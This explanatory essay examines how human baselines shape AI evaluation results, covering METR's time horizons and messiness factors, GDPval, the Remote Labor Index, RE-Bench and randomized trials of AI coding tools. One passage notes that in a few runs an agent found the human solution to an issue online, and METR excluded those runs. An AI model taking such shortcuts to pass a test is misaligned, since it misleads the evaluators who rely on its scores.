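Even when the human baseline comes from professionals, the result also depends on which tools and references they may use. METR's contractors could not use AI tools on most tasks, but could on RE-Bench. *TasteVal*'s experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. In medicine, Microsoft has compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians who could not consult references and later with physicians who could.

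MAI-DxO is an AI system that works through a simulated medical case by asking questions and ordering tests until it reaches a diagnosis. In a 2025 preprint, Nori, Daswani and colleagues tested it on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them partly because they are hard to diagnose. They reported that it diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, and 85.5% in its most accurate and most expensive setting. Physicians with 5 to 20 years of experience diagnosed 20% correctly, but the researchers had told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical information.

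Doctors with a puzzling patient would normally look things up, so that rule makes the physicians' score a poor estimate of how they perform at work. In Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, generalist physicians with reference materials got 36% of the very hard cases right, and MAI-DxO got 83%. MAI-DxO's success rate was four times the physicians' in the preprint and 2.3 times theirs in the later study. Reference materials may not explain the whole change, since the two studies may also differ in their physicians and cases.

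Both groups were generalists, and a hospital would normally send many of these patients to a specialist. On more typical emergency cases, where generalists have more experience, the physicians in the *Science* study got 47% right and MAI-DxO got 80%.

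## Which tasks are compared, and how the work is judged

The choice of tasks can remove most of a maintainer's advantage, and the grading method can lower a success rate from 38% to zero.

### Why fair tasks leave out what maintainers know

If an agent fails because nobody told it that the company rounds tax separately on each invoice line, the failure shows very little about its programming ability. A fair test has to supply such facts or avoid tasks that depend on them. Kwa and colleagues built their tasks around units of work that someone can reliably finish within a time limit, so these tasks usually need much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project.

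Suppose the company with the invoicing bug turned it into a test task. The instructions would have to state the rounding rule and describe the similar bug from last spring. The contractor might then finish in 25 minutes instead of 75, but the maintainer, who already knew all this, would still take about 10. The contractor would take 2.5 times as long as the maintainer instead of 7.5 times, although the bug and the people had not changed. The comparison would also leave out the time someone spent writing the instructions.

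The need to time people also shapes the tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because this lowers the expected cost of human baselines. If one slip could ruin a six-hour attempt, METR would pay for many ruined attempts. Long tasks are also expensive to baseline. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to do it.

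The resulting tasks are shorter and more forgiving than ordinary work, and their surroundings rarely change unless the worker changes them. Lee adds that real tasks often connect to other tasks and that goals can shift while people work.

The choice of tasks affects the estimated horizon even when all the tasks are self-contained. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved Claude Opus 4.6's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by as much as 57%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributed such shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and random noise.

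### METR's 16 messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much these simplifications help AI systems. Two contractors and a researcher checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features that often make real work harder. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

| Factor | When it is present |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | The task represents or comes from a real job, and nobody has deliberately simplified it |
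| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a few queries to a checker |
| Hard to reset | The worker cannot easily return to the starting point |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weak performer who knows the field but not the task has more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of the work |
| Changing environment | The surroundings change in ways that matter even if the worker does nothing |
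| Unclear causes | It is hard to tell whether the worker's own actions produced an effect |
| Scoring not fully automatic | A person has to judge some of the result |
| Implied purpose | A result can meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| Unstated scoring rules | Hidden criteria leave the worker unsure what to aim for |
| Opponents | Other agents or programs exploit weak play |
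| No way to check | The task offers no means of testing an answer before submitting it |
| Real-time coordination | The worker must coordinate with others or run several processes at once |
| Self-modification | The worker must alter itself or its tools, or build a new one |
| Self-improvement | The worker must permanently improve its performance on a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | The worker must find out things it could not have known in advance |
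| Novelty | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty |

Among tasks of the same length, each additional factor lowered the models' average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Near a 50% success rate, and with a typical slope of 0.6, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by about 15 points. Adding one factor therefore lowers the success rate about as much as making the task 45% longer.

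On tasks of less than an hour, models' success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner tasks. This is consistent with messiness delaying progress by a fixed amount without slowing it.

But the tasks covered only the clean end of the scale. They scored 3.2 on average and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. At 8 percentage points per factor, the success rate on such a paper would be 47 to 96 points lower than its length predicts. A 96-point reduction would often put the success rate below zero, so the relationship can't stay linear that far out, and the data don't show what form it takes there.

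Witkin points out that no model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks lasting a minute or more. Witkin thinks there is a strong case that METR should have made this its main result, because these tasks are the most realistic. However, the messier tasks also tended to be longer, so the raw score reflects both length and messiness. The 8-point estimate roughly separates the two effects. Kwa and colleagues chose messiness factors that they expected to be hard for models at the time, which probably exaggerates the effect of messiness and makes it a worse guide to much later models.

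None of the 16 factors matches what METR means by context. The closest is whether a task requires information seeking, but the worker can find that information, because someone new to the task had to be able to finish it. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about messy tasks but almost none about the advantage a maintainer gets from context.

### Two tests against paid professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues), published by OpenAI in September 2025, tests AI on office work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues), published a month later, tests it on freelance projects. Both compare AI's work with a professional's and count how often the AI's work is at least as good. The best AI systems scored 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

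| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the human work | Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience | Freelancers who had done the projects for paying clients |
| What they knew | The job from the inside, because they built each task from their own work | The client's brief and anything else the client told them |
| What the model gets | A written request, often with reference files | The brief and the project's input files |
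| Average human working time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours, with a median of 11.5 |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, animations, games and architectural designs |
| Who judges | Professionals from the same occupation, who do not know which work is human | Evaluators who ask whether a client would accept it in place of the freelancer's |
| Best score in autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
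| Later score | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

Context does not explain why AI did better on GDPval than on the freelancers' tasks. The GDPval professionals had more context than the freelancers, who were often new to the client, so if context had decided the results, AI would have done worse on GDPval.

The AI did better partly because the professionals had to put their knowledge into the prompts. Patwardhan and colleagues say that their prompts supply the full context, whereas people at work often have to discover it for themselves. When they cut the prompts to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. The graders came from the same occupation but not the same company, so they were unlikely to notice if a report ignored something that mattered only to the original employer.

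Task length explains part of the gap. If success rates fall with task length as they do on METR's software tasks, a system that succeeds 47.6% of the time on seven-hour tasks should succeed about 21% of the time on 29-hour tasks. Length does not account for the remaining drop from 21% to 2.5%.

Much of the rest probably comes from the kind of work. The language models of 2025 were good at text and spreadsheets but poor at 3D models and video. Mazeika and colleagues describe corrupt files, incomplete deliverables and amateurish work. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and collecting data from the web.

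A job's price is a poor substitute for examining the work involved. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's o1 on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, had no significant relationship with what clients paid.

The gap between the two tests' scores has narrowed from nineteenfold to about twofold, though this comparison is rough because the later scores come from different models eight months apart. Anthropic's November results also show how quickly AI performance on freelance work is changing. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, roughly half of Claude Fable 5.2's score.

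### How much time the people get

The time limit can determine whether humans or AI agents score higher on a task. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts on seven machine-learning research problems. With two hours each, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts of which only the best counted, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

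Although both results came from the same people and problems, someone could have cited the two-hour result as evidence that AI had overtaken researchers and the 32-hour result as evidence that it had not.

The agents' early lead is probably due in part to the time any newcomer needs to get started. After two hours, an expert may still be reading the code and waiting for a first experiment, while an agent has submitted several attempts. The experts gained more than the agents from each further hour.

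METR's time horizon uses only the people's eight-hour scores, which set its pass mark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), released in late 2024, reached that mark in 11% of its runs. OpenAI's o3, released six months later, reached it in 40%, so the old crossing point was already moving.

METR has since proposed measuring the crossing point directly, in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget, which covers computing for experiments as well as labor.

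METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two of the most active contributors, and a separate estimate by an AI model, suggested that people spend about 16 hours on each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, worked from an already highly optimized version. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

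GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. At the human rate, $10,000 should buy about 4%. But people had already made the easy gains before the models started, so the comparison is unfair to the models if the 16 hours reflect earlier, easier records.

The human baseline here is high-context, since the people interviewed worked on the project regularly. It also seems to include failures, because they said most of their time went into ideas that did not work. If METR had counted only successful work, as it does for time horizons, the human cost per gain would have been less than half as large, and the AI models would have looked worse in comparison.

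### Passing the tests and getting merged

In algorithmic scoring, a program decides whether the work is correct. For software, it usually runs unit tests, which check that the code gives the expected output for particular inputs. In holistic scoring, an expert judges whether the whole result is usable. METR used both methods on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 open-source issues. The pass rate on the maintainers' tests was 38%, and none of the 15 pull requests reviewed was mergeable.

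The two projects are stdlib-js, which has about 8 million lines of code, and hypothesis, which has about 100,000. The agent did not see the tests, so cheating was hard. But in a few runs it found the human solution online, and METR excluded those runs.

The next table gives the share of pull requests with each problem. Four of the 15 had passed the tests.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
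|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as brittle or hard-to-read code | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests showed little about anything except the core function. All 15 pull requests had at least three of these five problems, and three had all five.

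One issue asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji or accented letters. The maintainer's tests cover ten kinds of behavior, such as negative positions and family emoji. The agent's version reports an error if an input has the wrong type, while the maintainer's version doesn't check types. The tests don't cover this difference, and whether the extra checks are useful or redundant depends on the project's conventions.

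Zero out of 15 is too small a sample to show that the agent never produces mergeable work. If the true share were 18%, all 15 would still fail about one time in 20. METR's researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make each attempt mergeable, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The original maintainers took 78 minutes on average to do the jobs from scratch. By these figures, even the unmergeable work had some value, but the estimates are rough because the researchers had not written the original solutions and were comparing the agent's work with the finished human version.

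Strict projects also lower the score. Both of these projects have hundreds of contributors and demanding standards for tests and documentation, which many companies' internal tools lack. On METR's own repository, maintainers gave weaker models better marks. They judged all five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)'s attempts at the second part of issue 9 mergeable without changes, but gave zero to every model's attempts at three of the other tasks.

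METR followed this up in 2026 with the four open-source maintainers who accepted only 68% of the human changes that their projects had already merged. The maintainers also reviewed agents' solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and about half would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness towards human work. One way to adjust is to divide the agents' acceptance rate by the human one, so if maintainers accept 34% of the agents' solutions and 68% of the human ones, the agents' adjusted rate is 50%. Human contributors can normally respond to comments, but the agents had no chance to do so.

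The maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun reviewed newer models' work more favorably. According to The Decoder, the maintainer estimated that the project could in principle adopt about 70% of their ideas, though many were not very original. Adopting an idea is an easier standard than merging code unchanged, so the 70% and "about half" figures are not directly comparable.

Scoring rules also affect the measured time horizon. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of scoring each task pass or fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They considered the higher figure an overestimate, because averaging half marks on a task is usually easier than matching a person half the time.

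The gap between test results and reviewers' judgments could persist because developers train models on work that programs can mark. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so automatic marking is very useful. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up. Naam argues that testing models on work that programs can mark also biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks.

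METR gives two reasons to expect the gap to narrow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made partial progress on documentation and tests, so these softer skills might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point. AI judges could also provide training rewards for work that ordinary programs cannot grade, if their judgments are good enough.

### METR's November 2026 judgment tasks

Some research work has no tests to pass. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR included tasks relevant to AI research that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations of AI in one task, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

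Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems somewhat inconsistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps a design can be competent enough to clear METR's bar without being one its researchers would want to run.

Context probably matters more here than in METR's self-contained tasks. A useful evaluation for METR has to measure something its existing ones miss, with the resources METR has. The researchers know what METR has already tried, while a model has only the information they give it. A capable contractor in their first week might struggle for the same reason. Giving the models METR's records of earlier and abandoned evaluations would show how much of their shortfall comes from missing information.

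The result should also be compared with a human baseline, the share of METR researchers' designs that their colleagues would call useful without knowing who wrote them. That share may be well below 100%, as it was when maintainers reviewed human pull requests.

METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" rank the designs but don't measure how much better one is than another, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. The raters' standards may also rise as they see better work. To measure a year's progress, METR would need the same people to rate old and new designs together, without knowing which model produced each.

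## Who gains from AI assistance: newcomers and maintainers

The comparisons so far put an AI system's work beside a person's. Most programmers now use AI tools, and companies that pay for them want to know how much time the tools save programmers. Researchers measure this by comparing people who have the tool with similar people who don't, so the human baseline is the unaided worker.

Maintainers have more context than newcomers, so they finish tasks quickly without AI, and the tool can save them little time. But their context also lets them check the tool's output faster and more reliably.

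Suppose the maintainer and the contractor both ask an AI tool to fix the invoicing bug, which takes the maintainer 10 minutes unaided and the contractor 75. The tool gets such fixes right half the time. Writing the request takes each of them two minutes. Checking the result takes the maintainer 3.5 minutes and the contractor 8, the average times METR's maintainers and contractors took to score solutions. If the fix is wrong, they do the job themselves. On average, the maintainer then needs 2 + 3.5 + 5 = 10.5 minutes, 5% more than without the tool, and the contractor needs 2 + 8 + 37.5 = 47.5 minutes, 37% less.

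The contractor's saving is less certain because it depends on the contractor being able to tell a correct fix from a wrong one. METR's contractors agreed with one another much less than its maintainers did.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with high-context developers. Sixteen developers completed 246 issues in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each had made about 1,500 commits (saved changes to the code). The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. One of them, jsdom, is an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript, as a participant explains on domenic.me.

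Each developer listed real issues that they wanted to work on, splitting up any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. If they could, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

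The developers had to define each issue before it was randomly assigned, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Trials that count pull requests or lines of code lack this protection, because a tool can lead people to split up their work or write longer code, which raises the count.

The issues with AI took 19% longer than those without, with a 95% interval of 2 to 39%. The estimate comes from the formula

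log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

- T is the time the issue took.
- A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise.
- F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which corrects for differences in difficulty.
- α, β and δ are numbers that the fit chooses. The percentage effect of AI is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

Without this correction the gap is 34%, because slightly harder issues happened to land in the AI group.

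The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

When developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. On a job that takes 100 minutes unaided and 119 with AI, reviewing and waiting take about 15 minutes, not counting time spent writing prompts.

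### What explains the slowdown

Becker and Rush's team examined 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for the five below, unclear evidence for nine, and evidence against six, including outdated models, cheating and an unfamiliar editor.

| Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Familiarity with the project | AI slowed developers more on kinds of task they knew well |
| Unwritten knowledge | Developers said that the AI lacked it, and one compared the AI to a new contributor |
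| Large, complex projects | Developers said that the AI did worse in them, sometimes editing unrelated code |
| Unreliable output | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of them often had to make major changes to its code |
| Over-optimism | Developers kept using a tool that slowed them because they thought it saved time |

Context in METR's sense includes unwritten knowledge. One developer explained that the team knows what data will pass through the code and which odd line has to stay so that older versions keep working. The model lacks this knowledge, and the developer found it very hard to convey. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers use Cursor and similarly found that the main barrier was the agent's lack of unwritten knowledge about the repository.

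The evidence on familiarity comes from the developers' own ratings. For the later half of the issues, METR asked them before they started how expert they were at that type of task and how much reference material they would need. AI slowed them more on issues where they rated themselves expert and on issues where they expected to need little reference material. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence, since the trial was too small for firm comparisons between subgroups.

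These ratings don't separate context from skill. A maintainer who has known a project for five years may never have written a test for its web interface, and would rate that job as unfamiliar. One participant who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. The AI supplied general knowledge to someone who already had the context. The trial had no newcomers, so it can't show how much they would have gained.

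### History: trials with freelancers and company staff

Earlier trials had mostly found that AI saved time. In the best-known trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelancers through Upwork in 2022 to write a toy HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers. Of these, 45 chosen at random could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Everyone could see the 12 tests their program had to pass, and faster work earned more, from $20 up to $160.

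Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8% (confidence interval 21 to 89%). Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, but this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Participants underestimated Copilot's effect, guessing that it improved their productivity by 35%, whereas METR's developers overestimated the effect of AI on theirs.

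The freelancers had six years' experience on average, so they weren't beginners, but none of them had any context and the exercise needed none. The exercise also probably resembled a lot of the code the model had seen in training.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) tested an intermediate case, people working on unfamiliar code inside a familiar company. In the trial, 96 Google engineers were given ten files they had not seen before and asked to add a service that records messages. All had been at Google for at least a year, so they knew its tools. Those with three AI features took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. After adjustment for seniority and daily hours of coding, AI cut the time by 21%, but the interval runs from 40% less to 3% more. The trial found no significant difference between senior and junior engineers in how much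 AI helped.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, which gave Copilot to a random subset of their developers in their ordinary jobs. Across 4,867 developers, those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. Less experienced developers used it more and gained more. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the trials and the researchers analyzed the data. The effect varied by company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gives increases in weekly pull requests of 12.9 to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7% at Accenture.

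The next table converts these results to time per task. For the company trials, the conversion assumes that people worked the same hours and that their tasks stayed the same size.

| Trial | People | Knowledge of the code | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | None, and none needed | 56% less |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | New code, familiar company tools | 21% less |
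| *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* | 4,867 company developers | Their ordinary work | 21% less |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | Five years on the project | 19% more |

The top and bottom rows fit the idea that AI helps people most when they have the least context. The company trials fit it less well, because many of those developers presumably knew the code, and they still completed more tasks. Part of their gain could come from smaller pull requests. It may also matter that a programmer can judge a suggested line of code at a glance, while an agent's changes across several files take minutes to review.

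### METR's follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original 16 developers and 47 new ones. They again worked on their own projects, this time on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

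Either result alone is consistent with AI having made no difference. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is harder to attribute to chance, because it would be about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates were independent. But the earlier figure covers all 16 developers, and the six who didn't return may have differed from the ten who did.

METR thinks the new estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

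Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours unaided. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three, which reduces the total from 20 hours to 15.7, a saving of about 22%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Randomization can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits.

Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining times understate how long unaided work takes. Developers who ran an agent while working on something else also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, which could bias the result in either direction.

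METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. This probably drove away some of the people who most disliked working without AI, so better tools do not explain all of the rise in refusals.

Developers used to AI may work more slowly without it, either because they resent working that way or because they have lost some skill through lack of practice. That would lengthen the unaided times and make AI look better than it is. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The missing tasks are probably the larger problem, but because of this bias 18% isn't a strict lower bound.

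The first trial already had some of this selection. One participant, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, did not submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore overstate how much AI slowed these developers across all their work.

METR is considering several changes to the design. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept the unaided condition. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would prevent them from choosing tasks, but more of them would refuse. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also prevent task selection, but those tasks couldn't come from each developer's own project, so METR would lose the high-context baseline that made its first trial unusual.

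### Other evidence from 2026

People report much larger gains than the trials have measured. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would mean spending two-thirds less time per task. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been. The sample was not representative, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

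Estimates from inside AI companies are higher still. Anthropic staff who used its strongest internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

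AI can bring large gains in speed but only modest gains in value if people use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, respondents describe using agents largely in unfamiliar code or technologies, and 25% mention tasks they would otherwise have put off or given to someone else. These responses also fit the idea that AI helps most where people lack context. But 18% mention the time it takes to check the output, which sometimes exceeds the time saved.

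Some of the newcomers' gains may mean more work for maintainers, who review other people's changes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, a weaker method than randomizing. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The researchers attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in the later stages. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review, cites records from 22,000 developers in which review times and bugs per developer grew several times faster than the individual gains.

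AI can also slow how quickly newcomers gain context. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who used coding agents did a first task more accurately but understood the resulting code less well, and were no better at extending it afterwards. A new hire who hands the work to an agent might therefore finish sooner and still know little about the project a month later.

Code written with AI may not be harder for others to take over. Borg (2025) describes an experiment in which 151 people, nearly all professional developers, worked on a small Java application. Some added a feature with or without AI, and then others changed that code without AI. The second group took about as long whether or not the code had been written with AI. An application that small has little unwritten context to lose, though, so the result may not carry over to a project like jsdom.

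### How much context, tools and models explain

The developers in METR's second trial still had high context because they were working on their own projects, so less familiarity with the code can't explain the change from a slowdown to a likely speedup. Context may still limit the size of the gain, since the returning developers' 18% is well below the freelancers' 56%, even though the freelancers had a much weaker tool.

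The new recruits' results complicate this explanation. Some of their projects were smaller and newer, where maintainers should have less of an advantage, so AI should have helped the recruits more than it helped the returning developers, but it seems to have helped them less. The difference between 4% and 18% is only about one standard error, so chance could account for it, and the two groups may also have withheld different tasks.

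Better models probably explain much of the change between METR's trials. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* reports that models released a few months into 2025 could do far more with less guidance. But developers also moved from Cursor to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work for longer without supervision. The new models and tools arrived together, and METR did not test old models in new tools or new models in old tools. The strongest models' time horizons have at least tripled since late 2025, so current tools probably save more time than the second trial measured.

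The effect of practice with the tools is also hard to separate from the quality of the tools. In the first trial, developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor. Only one developer had more than 50 hours, and that developer worked faster with AI. The returning developers had had several more months to practise. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a two-day study of robotics engineers in industry, found that an agent did not make them faster or more likely to finish. Inexperience with agents was a major factor. The gap in code quality between work with and without the agent narrowed on the second day, partly because the researchers had reconfigured the agent.

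Seniority is a weak indicator of how much context an engineer has. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) found similar self-reported gains among junior, advanced and senior engineers in company surveys of Claude Code users. Familiarity with the codebase could still affect gains without showing up in these averages.

Pooling the published trials would not solve the problem either. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 16 estimates from 14 studies with very different designs. When studies differ in their participants, tasks, tools and output measures, comparing them can't show which difference caused their results to differ.

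None of the trials described here gave the same issues to both maintainers and newcomers, with and without AI. Such a trial would measure the effect of context directly, and repeating it with an older model would show how much the results depend on the model. It would need to be large. METR's first trial used 246 issues and still had a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide. Measuring the difference between two groups' gains that precisely takes about four times as many issues, nearly 1,000, and half of the participants would have to work without AI.

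## Which comparison answers which question

Until someone runs such a trial, decision-makers must choose among imperfect comparisons. It is usually most useful to compare the AI with whoever would otherwise do the work, under the conditions that person would have.

| Question | Baseline it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should a firm hire a freelancer or run an agent? | Low-context: freelancers with the same brief, and their price | A freelancer would also start without knowing the project |
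| Can an agent replace a maintainer? | High-context: the maintainer, on the project's real issues, with maintainers judging the work | The firm would lose what the maintainer knows |
| When will AI research be automated? | High-context: a laboratory's own researchers, and their pace without AI | A research team's yearly output involves much more than an outsider's work on one problem |
| How much does a model help an unskilled attacker? | Novices without the model, beside similar novices with it | Experts' scores show how hard a test is, not what novices can do with help |
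| How fast is AI improving? | A fixed kind of person, timed in the same way each year | If all the times are wrong by the same factor, the growth rate is still right |

### Hiring a freelancer or replacing a maintainer

A firm choosing between a freelancer and an agent also needs to compare prices. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research estimates that current frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take newcomers, so the 3% should be relative to a newcomer's cost.

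Suppose a contractor charges $100 for a small fix. An agent's attempt costs $3, checking it costs $15, and the agent succeeds half the time. A firm that tries the agent first, and hires the contractor only after a failure, pays $3 + $15 + 0.5 × $100 = $68 on average. At these prices, trying the agent first saves money if the agent succeeds more than 18% of the time.

But a maintainer on the same hourly pay who was ten times as fast, like METR's maintainers, would make the fix for $10. The firm would then lose money by running the agent, even if the agent never failed, unless the maintainer had no time to spare.

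The Remote Labor Index is the closest existing test to the freelancer question. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on it, well above the 18% in this example, while the best score a year earlier was 2.5%. The index's projects are much larger than a $100 fix and probably cost more to check. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if the cost of running agents grows faster than their time horizons, the strongest agents will become less competitive with people. Redwood Research finds that the cost of agents relative to people has not risen so far.

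Testing whether a model could replace a maintainer requires a different test, because much of the job is finding out what people want. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. A model had to build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. A simulated customer gave a broad description and revealed details only when asked. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, obtained about 65% of the requirements. Its overall score, based on the worst of three attempts on each test item, was 59.1%.

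The customer in this test knows all the requirements and always answers, so the test is easier than a real project, where the person who made a decision may have left. The main results compare only models, so it is unclear how many requirements a skilled contractor would have missed. If contractors new to the business and employees who knew it interviewed the same customer, comparing their results would show how much of the missing 35% comes from a lack of context.

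### How fast AI is improving

A constant error in the human times doesn't change the growth rate, but it can distort claims that AI has reached a particular level. For example, the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months.

A halt set at a two-month time horizon, or about 334 working hours, would come about five months early or late if METR's human times were all off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered. That factor is 1.2 doublings, at 131 days each. It would also be hard to measure when AI crossed the threshold, because METR has only estimates of human times for its longest tasks.

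METR (2026) argues that comparisons with people help predict how AI will do on entirely new tasks, but that many of these comparisons stop being useful as models become very good. When a model completes nearly every task that people can, researchers have to compare it with other models instead.

### The people in the companies' safety frameworks

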